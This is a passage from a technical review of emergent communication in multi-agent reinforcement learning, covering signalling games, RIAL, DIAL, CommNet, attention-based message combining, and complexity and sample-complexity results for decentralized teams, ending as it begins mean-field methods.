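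Let x be the probability that the sender transmits 1 in state 1, minus the probability that it transmits 1 in state 0. If the messages carry no information, x is 0, and the two perfect codes have x = 1 and x = −1. Let y be the same difference for the receiver: the probability that it picks 1 after message 1, minus the probability that it picks 1 after message 0. The expected reward is then

1/2 + xy/2

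The slope of this reward is y/2 with respect to x and x/2 with respect to y. If the receiver ignores the messages, y is 0 and the sender can't affect the reward. If the messages are random, x is 0 and the receiver can't affect it either. When both are 0, the team earns 1/2, the same as guessing, and neither agent can raise the reward by changing alone.

In this version the agents usually escape. If x and y have the same sign, each slope pushes the other quantity further from zero. If they have opposite signs, both shrink until the one closer to zero changes sign, and then both move away from zero.

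If one state is more common than the other, slightly informative messages may no longer give the receiver a reason to listen. Suppose state 0 occurs 70 per cent of the time. A receiver that ignores the messages and always picks 0 earns 0.7 on average. If the messages match the state 60 per cent of the time, state 0 is still more likely after either message, so the receiver should still always pick 0. The receiver gains by listening only once the messages are more than 70 per cent accurate, and the sender gains nothing from accuracy until the receiver listens. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about any task with a single best policy without communication. The paper adds that many training methods reward random choices to encourage exploration, which makes the messages more random. In its experiments,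 agents often failed to use the channel at all.

### More listeners, more senders

Adding receivers does little harm if each one earns its own point. With K receivers, the sender's slope is half the sum of their y values. Receivers that start with different leanings make contributions that partly cancel, but once the sender favours one code, every receiver earns more by adopting it. The other receivers' points add cross-agent noise, as in the counting game. If the team earns a reward only when all K receivers are right, the time to the first success grows exponentially with K, as it did for the agents that had to copy an announcement.

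Adding senders can be much worse. Suppose K senders each observe their own random bit, and one receiver has to say whether the number of 1s is odd. The expected reward becomes

1/2 + (y × x₁ × x₂ × … × x_K)/2

where y now measures how closely the receiver follows the parity of the messages. One sender's slope contains the xs of all the other senders. With nine senders and a perfect receiver, if the other eight senders each have x = 0.1, the slope for the ninth is 5 × 10^−9. For a lone sender it would be 0.5.

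Parity is an extreme case, because one wrong bit makes the whole answer wrong. If the receiver earned a point for each bit it named correctly, each of the nine senders would be playing a separate two-agent game with it, and the games would share a noisy reward. The receiver would still have to learn nine codes, unless all the senders used the same one.

### RIAL and DIAL

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced two systems that became the reference points for later work. The simpler one, Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), treats a message as one more action. Each agent's network estimates the value of every physical action and, separately, of every symbol. A robot with five moves and four symbols therefore needs 9 outputs, instead of the 20 needed to value every combination. Q-learning trains both sets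 of values. Foerster and colleagues also turned off experience replay, which reuses old experience, because non-stationarity makes that experience misleading.

Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) instead trains the sender using the receiver's errors in predicting reward. During training, the sender transmits a real number straight into the receiver's network. The receiver predicts its future reward and later compares the prediction with what happened. Because the message is an ordinary input to the receiver's network, the algorithm can compute how a slightly different message would change the prediction error, and it passes this gradient back to the sender's weights. After training, the sender rounds each number to a single bit.

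The rounding would destroy any code that relied on fine differences between numbers. To keep senders from learning such a code, DIAL adds random noise to each message during training and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Only values near 0 or 1 reliably survive the noise, so the senders learn to use those.

An appendix to the paper shows DIAL's advantage in a game much like the parity example. Two agents each observe a random bit, the first sends a one-bit message, and the second picks one of two actions. The reward is +1 or −1, depending on the parity of both bits and the action. Before the agents share a code, every message is followed by +1 and −1 equally often, so a RIAL sender's average learning signal is zero. DIAL's gradient also depends on the receiver's bit and action, and it does not average to zero. This works because a randomly initialized receiver's predictions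 already vary slightly with the message, even when its action stays the same.

DIAL needs centralized training because the algorithm must have access to the networks at both ends of the channel. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes continuous channels of this kind as turning the whole team into one large network. The sender no longer has to learn by trial and error how the receiver reacts.

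One test was based on a riddle about a hundred prisoners. Each day, a warden takes one prisoner, chosen at random, to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch and can flip it or announce that everyone has now visited the room. The team gains 1 point if the announcement is true and loses 1 if it is false. Foerster and colleagues used three and four prisoners. With four prisoners and ten days, each prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies. The paper reports this number as the total, but its formula for the team's policies gives 4^354,288.

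With three prisoners, both systems learned the best policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL learned it faster. DIAL used the switch to record whether one or two different prisoners had visited so far, the only possibilities in a game still in progress from the third day on. With four prisoners, DIAL with one shared network did best. RIAL with a separate network for each prisoner could not beat a team that had no switch. Sharing a network helps partly because every agent then sends and reads the same code.

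RIAL's clearest failure involved only two agents. Each saw an image of a handwritten digit and could send one bit at each of five steps before naming the other's digit. Four of the five bits arrived in time to be useful, which allows 16 codes for ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits and reached the best possible score, but RIAL failed to learn, even though a partial code would have helped. A single bit that splits the digits into any two groups raises the best rate of correct guesses from 10 to 20 per cent. Because RIAL failed with only two agents, a growing team cannot be the only reason that learned communication fails.

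### CommNet and larger teams

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, also passed gradients through the channel, but designed their system, CommNet, for teams whose size can change. It works as follows:

1. Each agent's network turns its observation into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector.
2. Each agent receives the average of the other agents' hidden vectors.
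3. A shared network combines this average with the agent's own vector to produce a new one.
4. The agents usually repeat the exchange once, and each then chooses an action.

The average has the same length no matter how many agents contribute to it, so the same weights work for three agents or thirty. Policy gradients train the actions, and ordinary gradients through the network train the messages.

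In the first test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 had to each pull a different lever out of five, knowing only their own identity numbers. CommNet agents trained by reward pulled 94 per cent of the levers, compared with 59 per cent for agents without messages. That baseline is weak, because five agents choosing at random would pull 67 per cent on average.

The other tests used larger teams. In a combat game, the agents fought an equal number of programmed opponents. In a traffic game, cars had to cross a junction, and a single collision counted as a failure. The figures below compare networks of the same type within each game.

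| Game | Agents | Without messages | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat, % won | 3 | 29.2 | 51.0 |
| Combat, % won | 5 | 34.2 | 44.5 |
| Combat, % won | 10 | 30.5 | 45.4 |
| One junction, % failed | up to 10 | 19.5 | 7.6 |
| Four junctions, % failed | up to 20 | 26.9 | 22.5 |

The combat results show no steady decline with team size, although they varied by 12 points or more between CommNet runs. In traffic, messages cut the failure rate by 61 per cent with up to ten cars and by 16 per cent with up to twenty. The twenty-car version also had a bigger map and more routes, so the number of cars may not be why messages helped less. In that version, letting cars hear only nearby cars gave a failure rate of 21.1 per cent, slightly lower than with full broadcast. Discrete symbols trained by reward did worse than no messages, with a failure rate of 28.2 per cent, although they had worked well on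 a small junction with at most five cars.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues expected CommNet to scale well, perhaps with more elaborate connections between agents. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) notes that all three of these early systems connected every agent to every other and that their tests used few agents.

### Rewards for signalling and listening

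Methods that pass gradients between agents can't train teams whose members learn separately. Eccles and colleagues kept the agents independent and gave them extra rewards for using the channel. In the signalling game, one of these rewards pushes x away from zero even while y is zero, and the other does the same for y.

The signalling reward favours messages that vary across situations but are fairly predictable within each one. The natural measure of this is mutual information, the uncertainty about a message minus the uncertainty that remains once the sender's situation is known. Maximizing it directly worked badly. Eccles and colleagues suspect this is because the best codes are completely deterministic, and a sender can't move gradually from one such code to another without behaving more randomly in between. They therefore set a moderate target for the randomness in each situation, typically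 half the maximum.

To compute the listening reward, the algorithm runs the listener's network twice, once with the real messages and once with zeros in their place. The reward grows with the difference between the two sets of action probabilities.

In the first task, a speaker saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who saw another digit and had to name the sum of the two. Eccles and colleagues ran each version 50 times and counted a run as good if its final reward exceeded 0.2, twice what a pair can earn without communicating. No runs were good with ordinary training, compared with 88 per cent with the listening reward alone, 98 per cent with the signalling reward alone, and 100 per cent with both. With the listening reward, the speaker's potential gain from the channel rose before the listener's, and with the signalling reward the order was reversed, which fitted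 the theory.

They also tried an idea from earlier work, rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, but it produced no good runs. The message that most influences a fixed listener doesn't have to be related to what the speaker has seen.

The second task, Treasure Hunt, had four tunnels. One agent could find the treasure but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search for it. Useful communication appeared in 28 per cent of runs without the extra rewards and 94 per cent with both. But the codes were often poor. In the run with the median score, the finder reported only on the rightmost tunnel and left its partner to search the other three. Eccles and colleagues present the rewards as a way to get the agents using the channel, after which the task reward has to improve the code. Both tasks had two agents, and the researchers left larger teams as an open question.

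### Messages that describe what the sender sees

*Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) trains the sender without the task reward. Each agent compresses its observation into a short string of symbols, which serves as its message. A second network reconstructs the observation's main features from that string, and training reduces the reconstruction error. The messages therefore carry information about the observation early in training, and only the listener has to learn by trial and error.

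The experiments compared four kinds of training on three tasks. In the first, two agents each saw a photograph and had to name the category of the other's. In the second, two agents had to open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents had to find a goal in as few steps as possible.

| Messages | Photographs, reward | Doors, reward | Goal, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
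| Trained by task reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Task reward plus signalling and listening rewards | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Trained by reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

When Lin and colleagues then trained a message policy by reward on top of the reconstruction code, results got worse in the first two tasks and stayed about the same in the third. They suggest the reward training brought back the problem of sender and listener having to explore together.

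The drawback is that agents describe everything they see, whether or not other agents need it. Lin and colleagues warn that the method may fail where agents must be selective about what they communicate. Larger teams would also make the listener's task harder. Each agent trains its own compressor, so two agents may use different symbols for the same thing, and a listener in a team of N has up to N − 1 codes to learn. In their design, the listener concatenates all the messages, so its input grows with each added agent.

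### A sender that imagines the receiver's inference

Even agents that have begun to communicate can get stuck with a code that doesn't distinguish every state. Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, studied a signalling game with three states, three messages and three actions. In the second state, the best action earned only slightly more reward than another action that was also safer when the receiver had mistaken the state. Independent Q-learners often settled on the safer action in both the second and the third state. The sender then had little incentive to distinguish those states and often sent the same message for both, so the receiver had no incentive to act differently.

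Bhatt and Buro's sender models a receiver that infers the state from the message by Bayes' rule, and it picks the message that would make the true state most probable. Suppose message A stands for the first state, message B stands for both of the others, and message C is unused. B would leave the receiver only 50 per cent sure of the second state. The algorithm scores an unused message as if it would make the receiver certain, so the sender tries C, which breaks the deadlock even though the reward gave it no incentive to try C. The method found the best policy in nearly all runs, across 1,000 random games with three states and 1,000 with 32.

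The evidence from Treasure Hunt is weaker. Inference-based messaging scored 14.29, against 11.55 for ordinary training. Bhatt and Buro describe its performance as similar to that of the signalling reward, which scored 14.22 in tests by Eccles and colleagues. But when Bhatt and Buro reran the signalling reward, it scored 16.45 and succeeded in all 12 runs, while inference-based messaging succeeded in 11. These tests also had only two agents.

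### Combining many messages

In a large team, a receiver also has to find the messages that matter to it. CommNet's average gives each sender a weight of 1/(N − 1), which is 1/2 in a team of three and 1/99 in a team of a hundred. The receiver's network can undo this weight by multiplying the average by N − 1, but separating the mixed messages is harder. If one message matters and the other N − 2 vary independently by a similar amount, the sum of the others varies about √(N − 2) times as much as the message that matters, which is 2.8 times for ten agents and 9.9 times for a hundred. During training, the gradient that each receiver passes back to a sender is also scaled by 1/(N − 1).

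Senders can reduce the mixing by sending vectors close to zero. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that most messages in the traffic game were like this, and that the rest formed distinct clusters. Some clusters came from cars at particular locations and coincided with another car braking. They suggest that the shared channel encourages near-zero messages because messages cannot be understood when all the cars communicate at once.

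Attention replaces the equal weights with learned ones. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) describes how TarMAC (Targeted Multi-Agent Communication) does this. Each sender attaches a key to its message, a short vector that indicates what the message is about. Each receiver forms a query, a vector that indicates what it needs. The product of query and key gives a relevance score. The softmax function then turns a receiver's scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

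If one sender scores 3 and all the others score 0, the relevant sender's weight is e³/(e³ + N − 2). This weight falls as the team grows, though far more slowly than it would if all messages were averaged equally. To get 90 per cent of the weight, the relevant sender must outscore the others by 4.3 with ten agents and by 6.8 with a hundred.

Sun, Shen and How (2020) point out in *Scaling Up Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Systems* that softmax never gives a sender a weight of exactly zero, so a large team always adds some irrelevant material. They built on an alternative called sparsemax, which finds the non-negative weights that add up to 1 and lie closest to the raw scores. Under sparsemax, a sender whose score is at least 1 higher than every other sender's gets all the weight.

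| | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 24 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant sender's weight, average | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Relevant sender's weight, softmax with a lead of 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Relevant sender's weight, sparsemax with a lead of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scores to compute for the whole team | 6 | 90 | 552 | 9,900 |

Sun and colleagues' version learns how to transform the scores before this step. It earned higher rewards than ordinary attention with 30 agents covering landmarks and with 20 agents arranging themselves into two pentagons. In the pentagon task, the agents learned to communicate mainly within two groups, each with a leader at its centre. When a receiver gives a sender zero weight during training, the sender gets no gradient from that receiver, so an early mistake about which senders matter may be slow to correct. The method must also score every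 permitted pair before discarding most of them. Wittner identifies this pairwise computation as an obstacle to using attention in very large teams.

Zhu and colleagues describe several designs that use gates or schedules to reduce the number of messages before they are combined. In IC3Net, an extension of CommNet, each agent decides at every step whether to send its message to everyone or to no one. IC3Net also gives agents individual rewards, which makes credit easier to assign but requires a task where such rewards make sense. ATOC (Attentional Communication) lets an agent decide from its own observation whether to form a group with nearby agents. A recurrent network then processes the members' messages in sequence and sends a combined message back to each member. For channels with limited capacity, SchedNet chooses a fixed number of agents to broadcast at each step.

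These methods all add decisions that training has to get right and that a fixed communication graph would avoid. Ten IC3Net agents have 1,024 combinations of open and closed gates, and a hundred have about 10^30. A scheduler that picks three senders has 120 choices with ten agents and 161,700 with a hundred. ATOC avoids long-range links, so it can miss a distant agent that has crucial information. Gates also make sender and listener depend on each other again. Early in training, messages mean little, so an agent may learn to keep its gate closed before its messages become useful.

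### A test with 3, 8, 16 and 24 agents

Wittner's review of 29 publications states that TarMAC's attention consistently improves on standard message passing. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication Learned with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Somers and colleagues, 2023) compared averaging and attention directly and found the opposite.

Each episode in Vanneste and colleagues' test lasts one step. The environment picks two labels from a pool and randomly gives each agent one of them. Each agent must then state exactly how many others have the same label, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. All agents share one network based on CommNet and exchange messages of 16 numbers once before answering. One version averages the incoming messages, another uses softmax attention with a query based on the agent's own message and observation, and a third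 has no communication. The researchers trained each version five times and averaged the rewards over the last tenth of training.

The scores below are for a pool of three labels. For comparison, the table adds two calculated columns right after the team size, which show the success rates of a random answer and of an agent that always gives the most likely count.

| Agents | Random answer | Most likely count | No messages | Average | Attention |
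|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.379 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.149 | 0.930 | 0.858 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.196 | 0.073 | 0.564 | 0.492 |
| 24 | 0.042 | 0.161 | 0.065 | 0.381 | 0.363 |

Every method got worse as agents were added, including the one without messages. Averaging beat attention with more than three agents, but the gaps were smaller than the spread between runs. With eight agents, that spread was about 0.14 for averaging and 0.18 for attention. The results give no sign that attention helps, but they are too noisy to show that averaging is better. The task may also suit averaging, since every message matters equally to an agent counting labels.

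Messages still helped a great deal with 24 agents, where the averaging team scored almost six times as much as the silent one. But the test cannot show how much of the decline is due to communication, because the number of possible answers grew from 3 to 24 along with the team. The 24 silent agents could have scored 0.161 by always giving the most likely count, which requires no communication, but they scored only 0.065, and silent teams of every other size also fell short of that strategy. Something in the training made even a constant answer hard to learn, and the communicating agents were trained with the same method.

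Averaging also preserves the information the agents need. With three labels and 16 numbers per message, each label can have its own number, which the sender sets to 1 if it has that label and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the average by N − 1 then gives the exact count for any team size. The hard part was learning such a code and reading it precisely. One more matching label changes the average by 1/2 with three agents but by only 1/23 with twenty-four, and an answer that is off by one gets no reward.

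Vanneste and colleagues also kept the team at three agents and enlarged the pool from 3 labels to 24. Averaging fell only from 1.000 to 0.993, while attention fell to 0.847. To see why averaging fell so little, they trained three agents with eight labels and messages of four numbers. The agents used only two of the four, and placed the labels along a curve so that nearly every pair of labels had a different average. With eight labels, two incoming messages can combine in only 36 ways, whereas a team of 24 agents would have to distinguish 624 combinations.

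The experiment had no control team in which every agent received all the labels directly, which would have separated the two explanations. If that team's score had also fallen with 24 agents, the problem would have been learning to answer, and if it had stayed near 1, the problem would have been learning to communicate. Wittner's review, published three years later, still lists standardized benchmarks among the field's unmet needs.

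## What can be proved about learning to communicate

The experiments don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the training methods and how much from the problem itself. Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein answered part of this question in 2002 by proving that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete even with two agents.

### Two agents are enough

NEXP is a class of yes-or-no problems, such as "can this team earn at least 10 points?" If the answer is yes, a computer can confirm it by checking a proposed solution, but the solution's length and the time needed to check it may both be exponential in the length of the problem's description. For example, with two possible observations per step, an agent's policy must specify an action at 7 decision points if the agent makes three decisions, and at about a billion if it makes thirty.

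"Complete" means that Dec-POMDPs are in NEXP and are at least as hard as every other problem in it. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no such algorithm can solve every two-agent Dec-POMDP, whether or not P equals NP. The result concerns planning, where the rules of the task are known in advance. Learning is no easier, because a planner that knows the rules could simulate the trials a learner would use.

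The proof uses a tiling puzzle, which asks whether tiles can cover a huge board so that neighbouring tiles match. The environment gives each of two agents a position on the board, and each must name the tile at its position without knowing the other's position. If the positions are the same, the agents must name the same tile, and if they are adjacent, the tiles must match. The agents can be sure of passing only if they have agreed on a complete valid tiling in advance. The board can be huge because 20 bits are enough to name any one of a million squares.

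If the agents could compare positions before answering, the puzzle would be trivial, because they would need only one matching pair of tiles. In general, free and complete sharing turns a Dec-POMDP into a POMDP, which has a single decision-maker. Solving a POMDP is still PSPACE-hard, as Liu, You and Zhang (2026) note in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The task becomes an ordinary Markov decision process only if the pooled observations always reveal the state. A planner can then solve it in time polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions.

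A polynomial-time problem can still take too long to solve for a large team, because these results measure difficulty against the size of a description that lists every state and every joint action. A planner that visits each of the ten robots' 10^20 joint positions once is impractical, but it still counts as polynomial.

### Choosing what to share

Real channels lie somewhere between silence and free, complete sharing. Liu, You and Zhang model this middle ground. Each step of their model runs as follows:

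1. Each agent makes an observation.
2. A fixed protocol, called baseline sharing, releases some information to the whole team. For example, it might release everything the agents observed and did up to the previous step.
3. Each agent chooses which of its remaining observations and actions to release as well. This is additional sharing, and the team pays a cost between 0 and 1 that depends on what the agents release.
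4. Each agent acts, and the team earns a reward between 0 and 1.

Common information is everything the agents have shared so far, and private information is what only one agent knows. The team tries to maximize its total reward minus the total penalty for sending messages.

The messages in this model are actual observations and actions, which every receiver already understands. Agents learn what to share and when, but they do not have to invent a code. The model leaves out the difficulty that made RIAL fail in the two-agent digit game, so a guarantee proved in it does not show that agents can learn what arbitrary symbols mean.

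### Who knows what, and when

Control theorists call the pattern of who knows what, and when, an information structure. To define it, they treat each agent at each step as a separate decision-maker. The main types are:

- **Classical.** Every decision-maker knows everything that earlier decision-makers knew. A single robot with a perfect memory is the simplest example.
- **Quasi-classical.** A decision-maker knows what an earlier one knew whenever the earlier one's action could affect its information. Suppose robot A pushes a crate that robot B later sees, and A's observations reach B by then. Robot C works in another building and affects neither of them, so it can keep its observations to itself. In the strict version, B must also know what A did.
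- **Non-classical.** B sees that the crate has moved but does not know what A had observed before pushing it.

In the non-classical case, A's push is also a message to B. B has to infer what A might have seen, and that inference depends on A's policy. A therefore has a reason to choose its pushes partly to inform B, which control theorists call signalling.

Liu and colleagues classify each task by its structure before any additional sharing. They note that most experiments on learned communication have no baseline sharing. Without it, a task is generally non-classical if one agent's actions affect what another later observes, as in the combat and traffic games that Sukhbaatar and colleagues used to test CommNet.

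### What makes sharing intractable

Non-classical tasks are PSPACE-hard in this model, even when the team as a whole has good sensors. Liu and colleagues prove this with three agents. The first faces an arbitrary POMDP, possibly with very poor observations. The other two have sensors that cover the entire state, but sharing anything carries a penalty of 1, while the reward for the whole task is at most 1/2. The best team therefore never shares, and the first agent has to solve the POMDP alone.

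A quasi-classical task can also become intractable, because additional sharing may create new dependencies between agents. Liu and colleagues therefore impose four conditions.

| Condition | Difficulty without it |
|---|---|
| Pooled observations always carry some information about the state | PSPACE-hard, even with full sharing |
| Agents decide what to share from common information alone | NP-hard |
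| Agents neither remember nor share actions that have no effect on the state | NP-hard |
| Pooled observations stay informative without any one agent's contribution | PSPACE-hard |

Both NP-hardness results use a problem that Tsitsiklis and Athans studied in 1985. Two agents each see a private signal and pick one of two options, and the penalty depends on both signals and both options. Finding the best pair of rules for picking an option from a signal is NP-hard. If agents can use private information to decide what to share, the choice of which old observation to release can represent the choice of option. An action that has no physical effect can also represent that choice if the agent can share the action.

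The second condition removes much of what people usually want from communication. In the usual version of the model, an agent's communication choice is a list of items to release, and the condition means that the whole team could have predicted this list. The team can schedule a report from robot 3 because nobody has heard from it for five steps, but robot 3 cannot use the fact that it has just found the parcel as a reason to report. The condition also excludes observation-based gates like those in ATOC.

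The first condition is formally called γ-observability. It requires that, for any two probability distributions over states, the resulting distributions of joint observations differ by at least γ times as much as the state distributions do. A sensor that reports the true state 90 per cent of the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 0.9. The parcel task has γ = 0, because when all the robots stand in one corner, they observe the same thing wherever else on the grid the parcel lies.

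### What the guarantees cost

When a task is quasi-classical and meets all four conditions, Liu and colleagues can convert it into one where beliefs do not depend on past policies. The common information then determines how likely each state is and how likely each agent is to hold any given private information. A planner can therefore work backwards from the last step without considering every policy that might have led there.

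Observability also makes old information fade in importance. On average, beliefs based on the last L steps of common information come within ε of beliefs based on the full history if

L ≥ C γ^−4 log(|S|/ε)

where |S| is the number of states and C is a constant that is the same for every task. The planner then needs a separate plan for each possible recent history, and there are about (|O| × |A|)^L of them, where |O| and |A| are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. The total time is polynomial in this number, the number of states, the length of the task and 1/ε. Learning without a known model has a bound of the same form for both time and samples. Because L grows with the logarithm of |S|, such bounds are called quasi-polynomial.

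For each recent history, the planner must still solve a one-step team decision problem, which is NP-hard in general. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that these one-step problems are easy to solve, and they list eight baseline protocols for which the full guarantee holds. In one, all agents share all their information after a one-step delay. In another, a single agent controls the state and shares its information immediately, while the others share theirs after a fixed delay.

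Seven of the eight protocols need further restrictions on the task. For four of them, the reward must be a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action, which rules out the all-ones game. For the other three, there is a choice of restrictions. One option is that the agents can be ordered so that each agent's observation reveals the observations of all the agents before it. Another is that each agent has its own local state, which evolves separately and which only that agent observes. But if these local states can vary independently, the other agents cannot detect a change in one of them, so the task violates the fourth condition in the table.

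The bounds depend heavily on *N*. If each agent has *o* possible observations and *a* possible actions, then |O| × |A| is (*oa*)^*N*. If the state also combines *N* individual situations, log |S| grows in proportion to *N*, and so does *L*. The number of recent histories is then exponential in *N*², even with γ fixed.

In some tasks γ shrinks as well. Suppose N agents stand in a ring with N switches between them, and each agent reads the two switches next to it with 95 per cent accuracy. Every switch has two readers, so the readings stay informative if one agent drops out. But a single misreading turns an even number of "on" switches into an odd one. In a large ring, the readings therefore barely distinguish the uniform distribution over all settings with an even number of switches on from the uniform distribution over all settings with an odd number. The difference between the two distributions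 shrinks by a factor of 0.9^N in the readings, and γ can be no larger than 0.9^N.

The figures below give each agent two actions, set C to 1 and leave out ε.

| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible γ | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Steps of history, L | 3.2 | 7.4 | 469 | 63,000 |
| Recent histories, (8^N)^L | 10^6 | 10^20 | 10^4,235 | 10^1,146,000 |

These are upper limits on what the algorithm might need, and a particular task may be far easier. But in this example, the guarantee is already uninformative for ten agents.

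Liu and colleagues tested their algorithms on two standard benchmarks with two agents each. In Dectiger, the agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and in Grid3x3, two robots try to meet on a small grid. By default, the agents shared information with a one-step delay, and each additional item they shared carried a fixed penalty. The scores below are rewards minus these penalties, averaged over 20 training runs.

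| Task | No additional sharing | Price 0.1 | Price 0.01 | Everything shared free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dectiger, 10 steps | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3, 4 steps | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid3x3, 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Teams generally scored higher when the penalty for sending messages was smaller, as Liu and colleagues conclude. The last entry is an exception. Extra information without a penalty cannot lower a team's best possible score, so that score is at least 0.73 here. Rewards in these tests were never negative, so the best possible score also cannot fall when the task gets longer, yet the fully informed team's score dropped from 0.48 to 0.15. The algorithm missed a much better policy, even though there were only two agents and their messages needed no code.

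### Removing the product of action counts

A separate line of theory tackles the number of joint actions. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, call its exponential growth the "curse of multiagents". They study Markov games, in which every player observes the full state and may have its own reward. A team with a shared reward is a special case. An earlier algorithm needed a number of episodes proportional to the product of all the players' action counts. V-learning finds what is called a coarse correlated equilibrium in about

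H^5 S A / ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode, S is the number of states, and A is the largest number of actions that any one player has. The number of players does not appear.

V-learning achieves this saving by storing one value per state instead of a Q-value for every state and joint action. To choose actions, each player runs a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options using only the results of the options picked. V-learning uses bandit algorithms whose guarantees hold even if the rewards change arbitrarily over time, so non-stationarity caused by other learners does not invalidate them. The players learn independently and do not need to know one another's actions.

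Q-FTRL, which Li, Chi, Wei and Chen published in 2022, also avoids the product of the players' action counts. It needs about H^4 S (A_1 + … + A_N) / ε² samples, where A_i is the number of actions of player i. This requirement grows more slowly with the length of the task, but Q-FTRL needs a simulator that can produce a transition from any chosen state and joint action. Such a simulator removes the need to explore, because the learner can sample any situation directly (Chen, Chi and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

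Each robot picks one of five moves and one of four symbols, so it has 20 choices. The table shows how the bounds grow if we count only the robots' positions as the state and leave out H and ε.

| Bound proportional to | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States × product of choices | 4 × 10^6 | 8 × 10^9 | 10^33 | 10^330 |
| States × sum of choices (Q-FTRL) | 4 × 10^5 | 6 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^203 |
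| States × largest number of choices (V-learning) | 2 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^201 |

For ten robots, V-learning reduces the bound by a factor of about 500 billion, but the bound is still far too large to be practical. V-learning does not reduce the number of states, which is exponential in N here. Jin and colleagues also list a lower bound of H^3 S A / ε², so no algorithm can remove the factor S for games in general.

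These results also assume that every robot observes the full state, so no message can tell a robot anything new about where the parcel is. Messages could still help the robots coordinate their choices. Jin and colleagues place partial observation, where messages could also share what each robot sees, outside the scope of their work.

The guarantee may be of little use to a team, even in a game with nothing to observe. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players may coordinate their choices through shared random numbers, and no player can gain by switching alone to a strategy that ignores them. Both the best team policy and many bad ones meet this definition.

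The all-ones game, in which a team earns a point only when every agent picks 1, shows how bad these equilibria can be. It has one state, one step and two actions, so V-learning's bound is the same for any number of agents. Yet a team that starts with random choices needs about 2^N plays to see its first reward. Both can be true because the bound is on reaching an equilibrium, and a team that always picks 0 is in equilibrium because no agent can earn a reward by changing its choice alone. Random play is nearly an equilibrium too. With ten agents, it earns an average of one point in 1,024 plays, and an agent that switches to always picking 1 raises this only to two points. An algorithm could therefore satisfy the guarantee to within an error of 0.001 without learning anything.

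In the signalling game, the agents are also in equilibrium when the sender sends random messages and the receiver ignores them, so a guarantee that learning reaches an equilibrium would not guarantee that the team learns to communicate.

No algorithm can find the best team policy for every task in as few plays as V-learning needs. Suppose ten robots have 20 choices each, and they earn a point only when they make one secret joint choice. Each failure rules out only one possibility, so if the secret choice is random, any method needs about 5 × 10^12 plays on average to find it. Proving that a method can avoid this search requires a further assumption about the task, for example that each agent's reward depends only on its neighbours.

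## Battles between large teams: replacing other agents with their average

One way to make very large teams manageable is to assume that an agent needs to know only what its neighbours are doing on average. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly in Battle, a computer game where two armies of identical agents fight on a grid.

### The Battle gridworld

Battle is part of MAgent, a platform for experiments with hundreds of agents or more. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) report in *MAgent* that the platform can run up to a million agents on a single server. Under the current rules, given in the Farama Foundation's *Battle*, each team has 81 agents and the map is 45 by 45 cells. At every step an agent can stay idle, move to one of 12 nearby cells or attack one of the 8 cells around it. With 21 actions per agent, a team has 21^81 joint actions, or about 10^107.

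An agent sees a 13 by 13 area around itself, including the position and health of every agent in it. Each attack removes 2 of the target's 10 health points, and the target regains 0.1 per step, so attackers do best when several of them pick the same target. The game ends when one team is dead or after 1,000 steps. Most of the experiments below used 64 agents per team.

Unlike the agents in earlier sections, Battle agents earn individual rewards: 5 points for a kill, 0.2 for hitting an opponent, and small penalties for each time step, for attacking and for dying. This removes much of the credit assignment problem, but it gives an agent little reason to help a teammate win a fight.

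### From many neighbours to one average

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simplify an agent's Q-function in two steps. They first assume that it is an average over pairs, each made up of agent j and one of its N_j neighbours:

Q_j(s, a) = (1/N_j) Σ_k Q_j(s, a_j, a_k)

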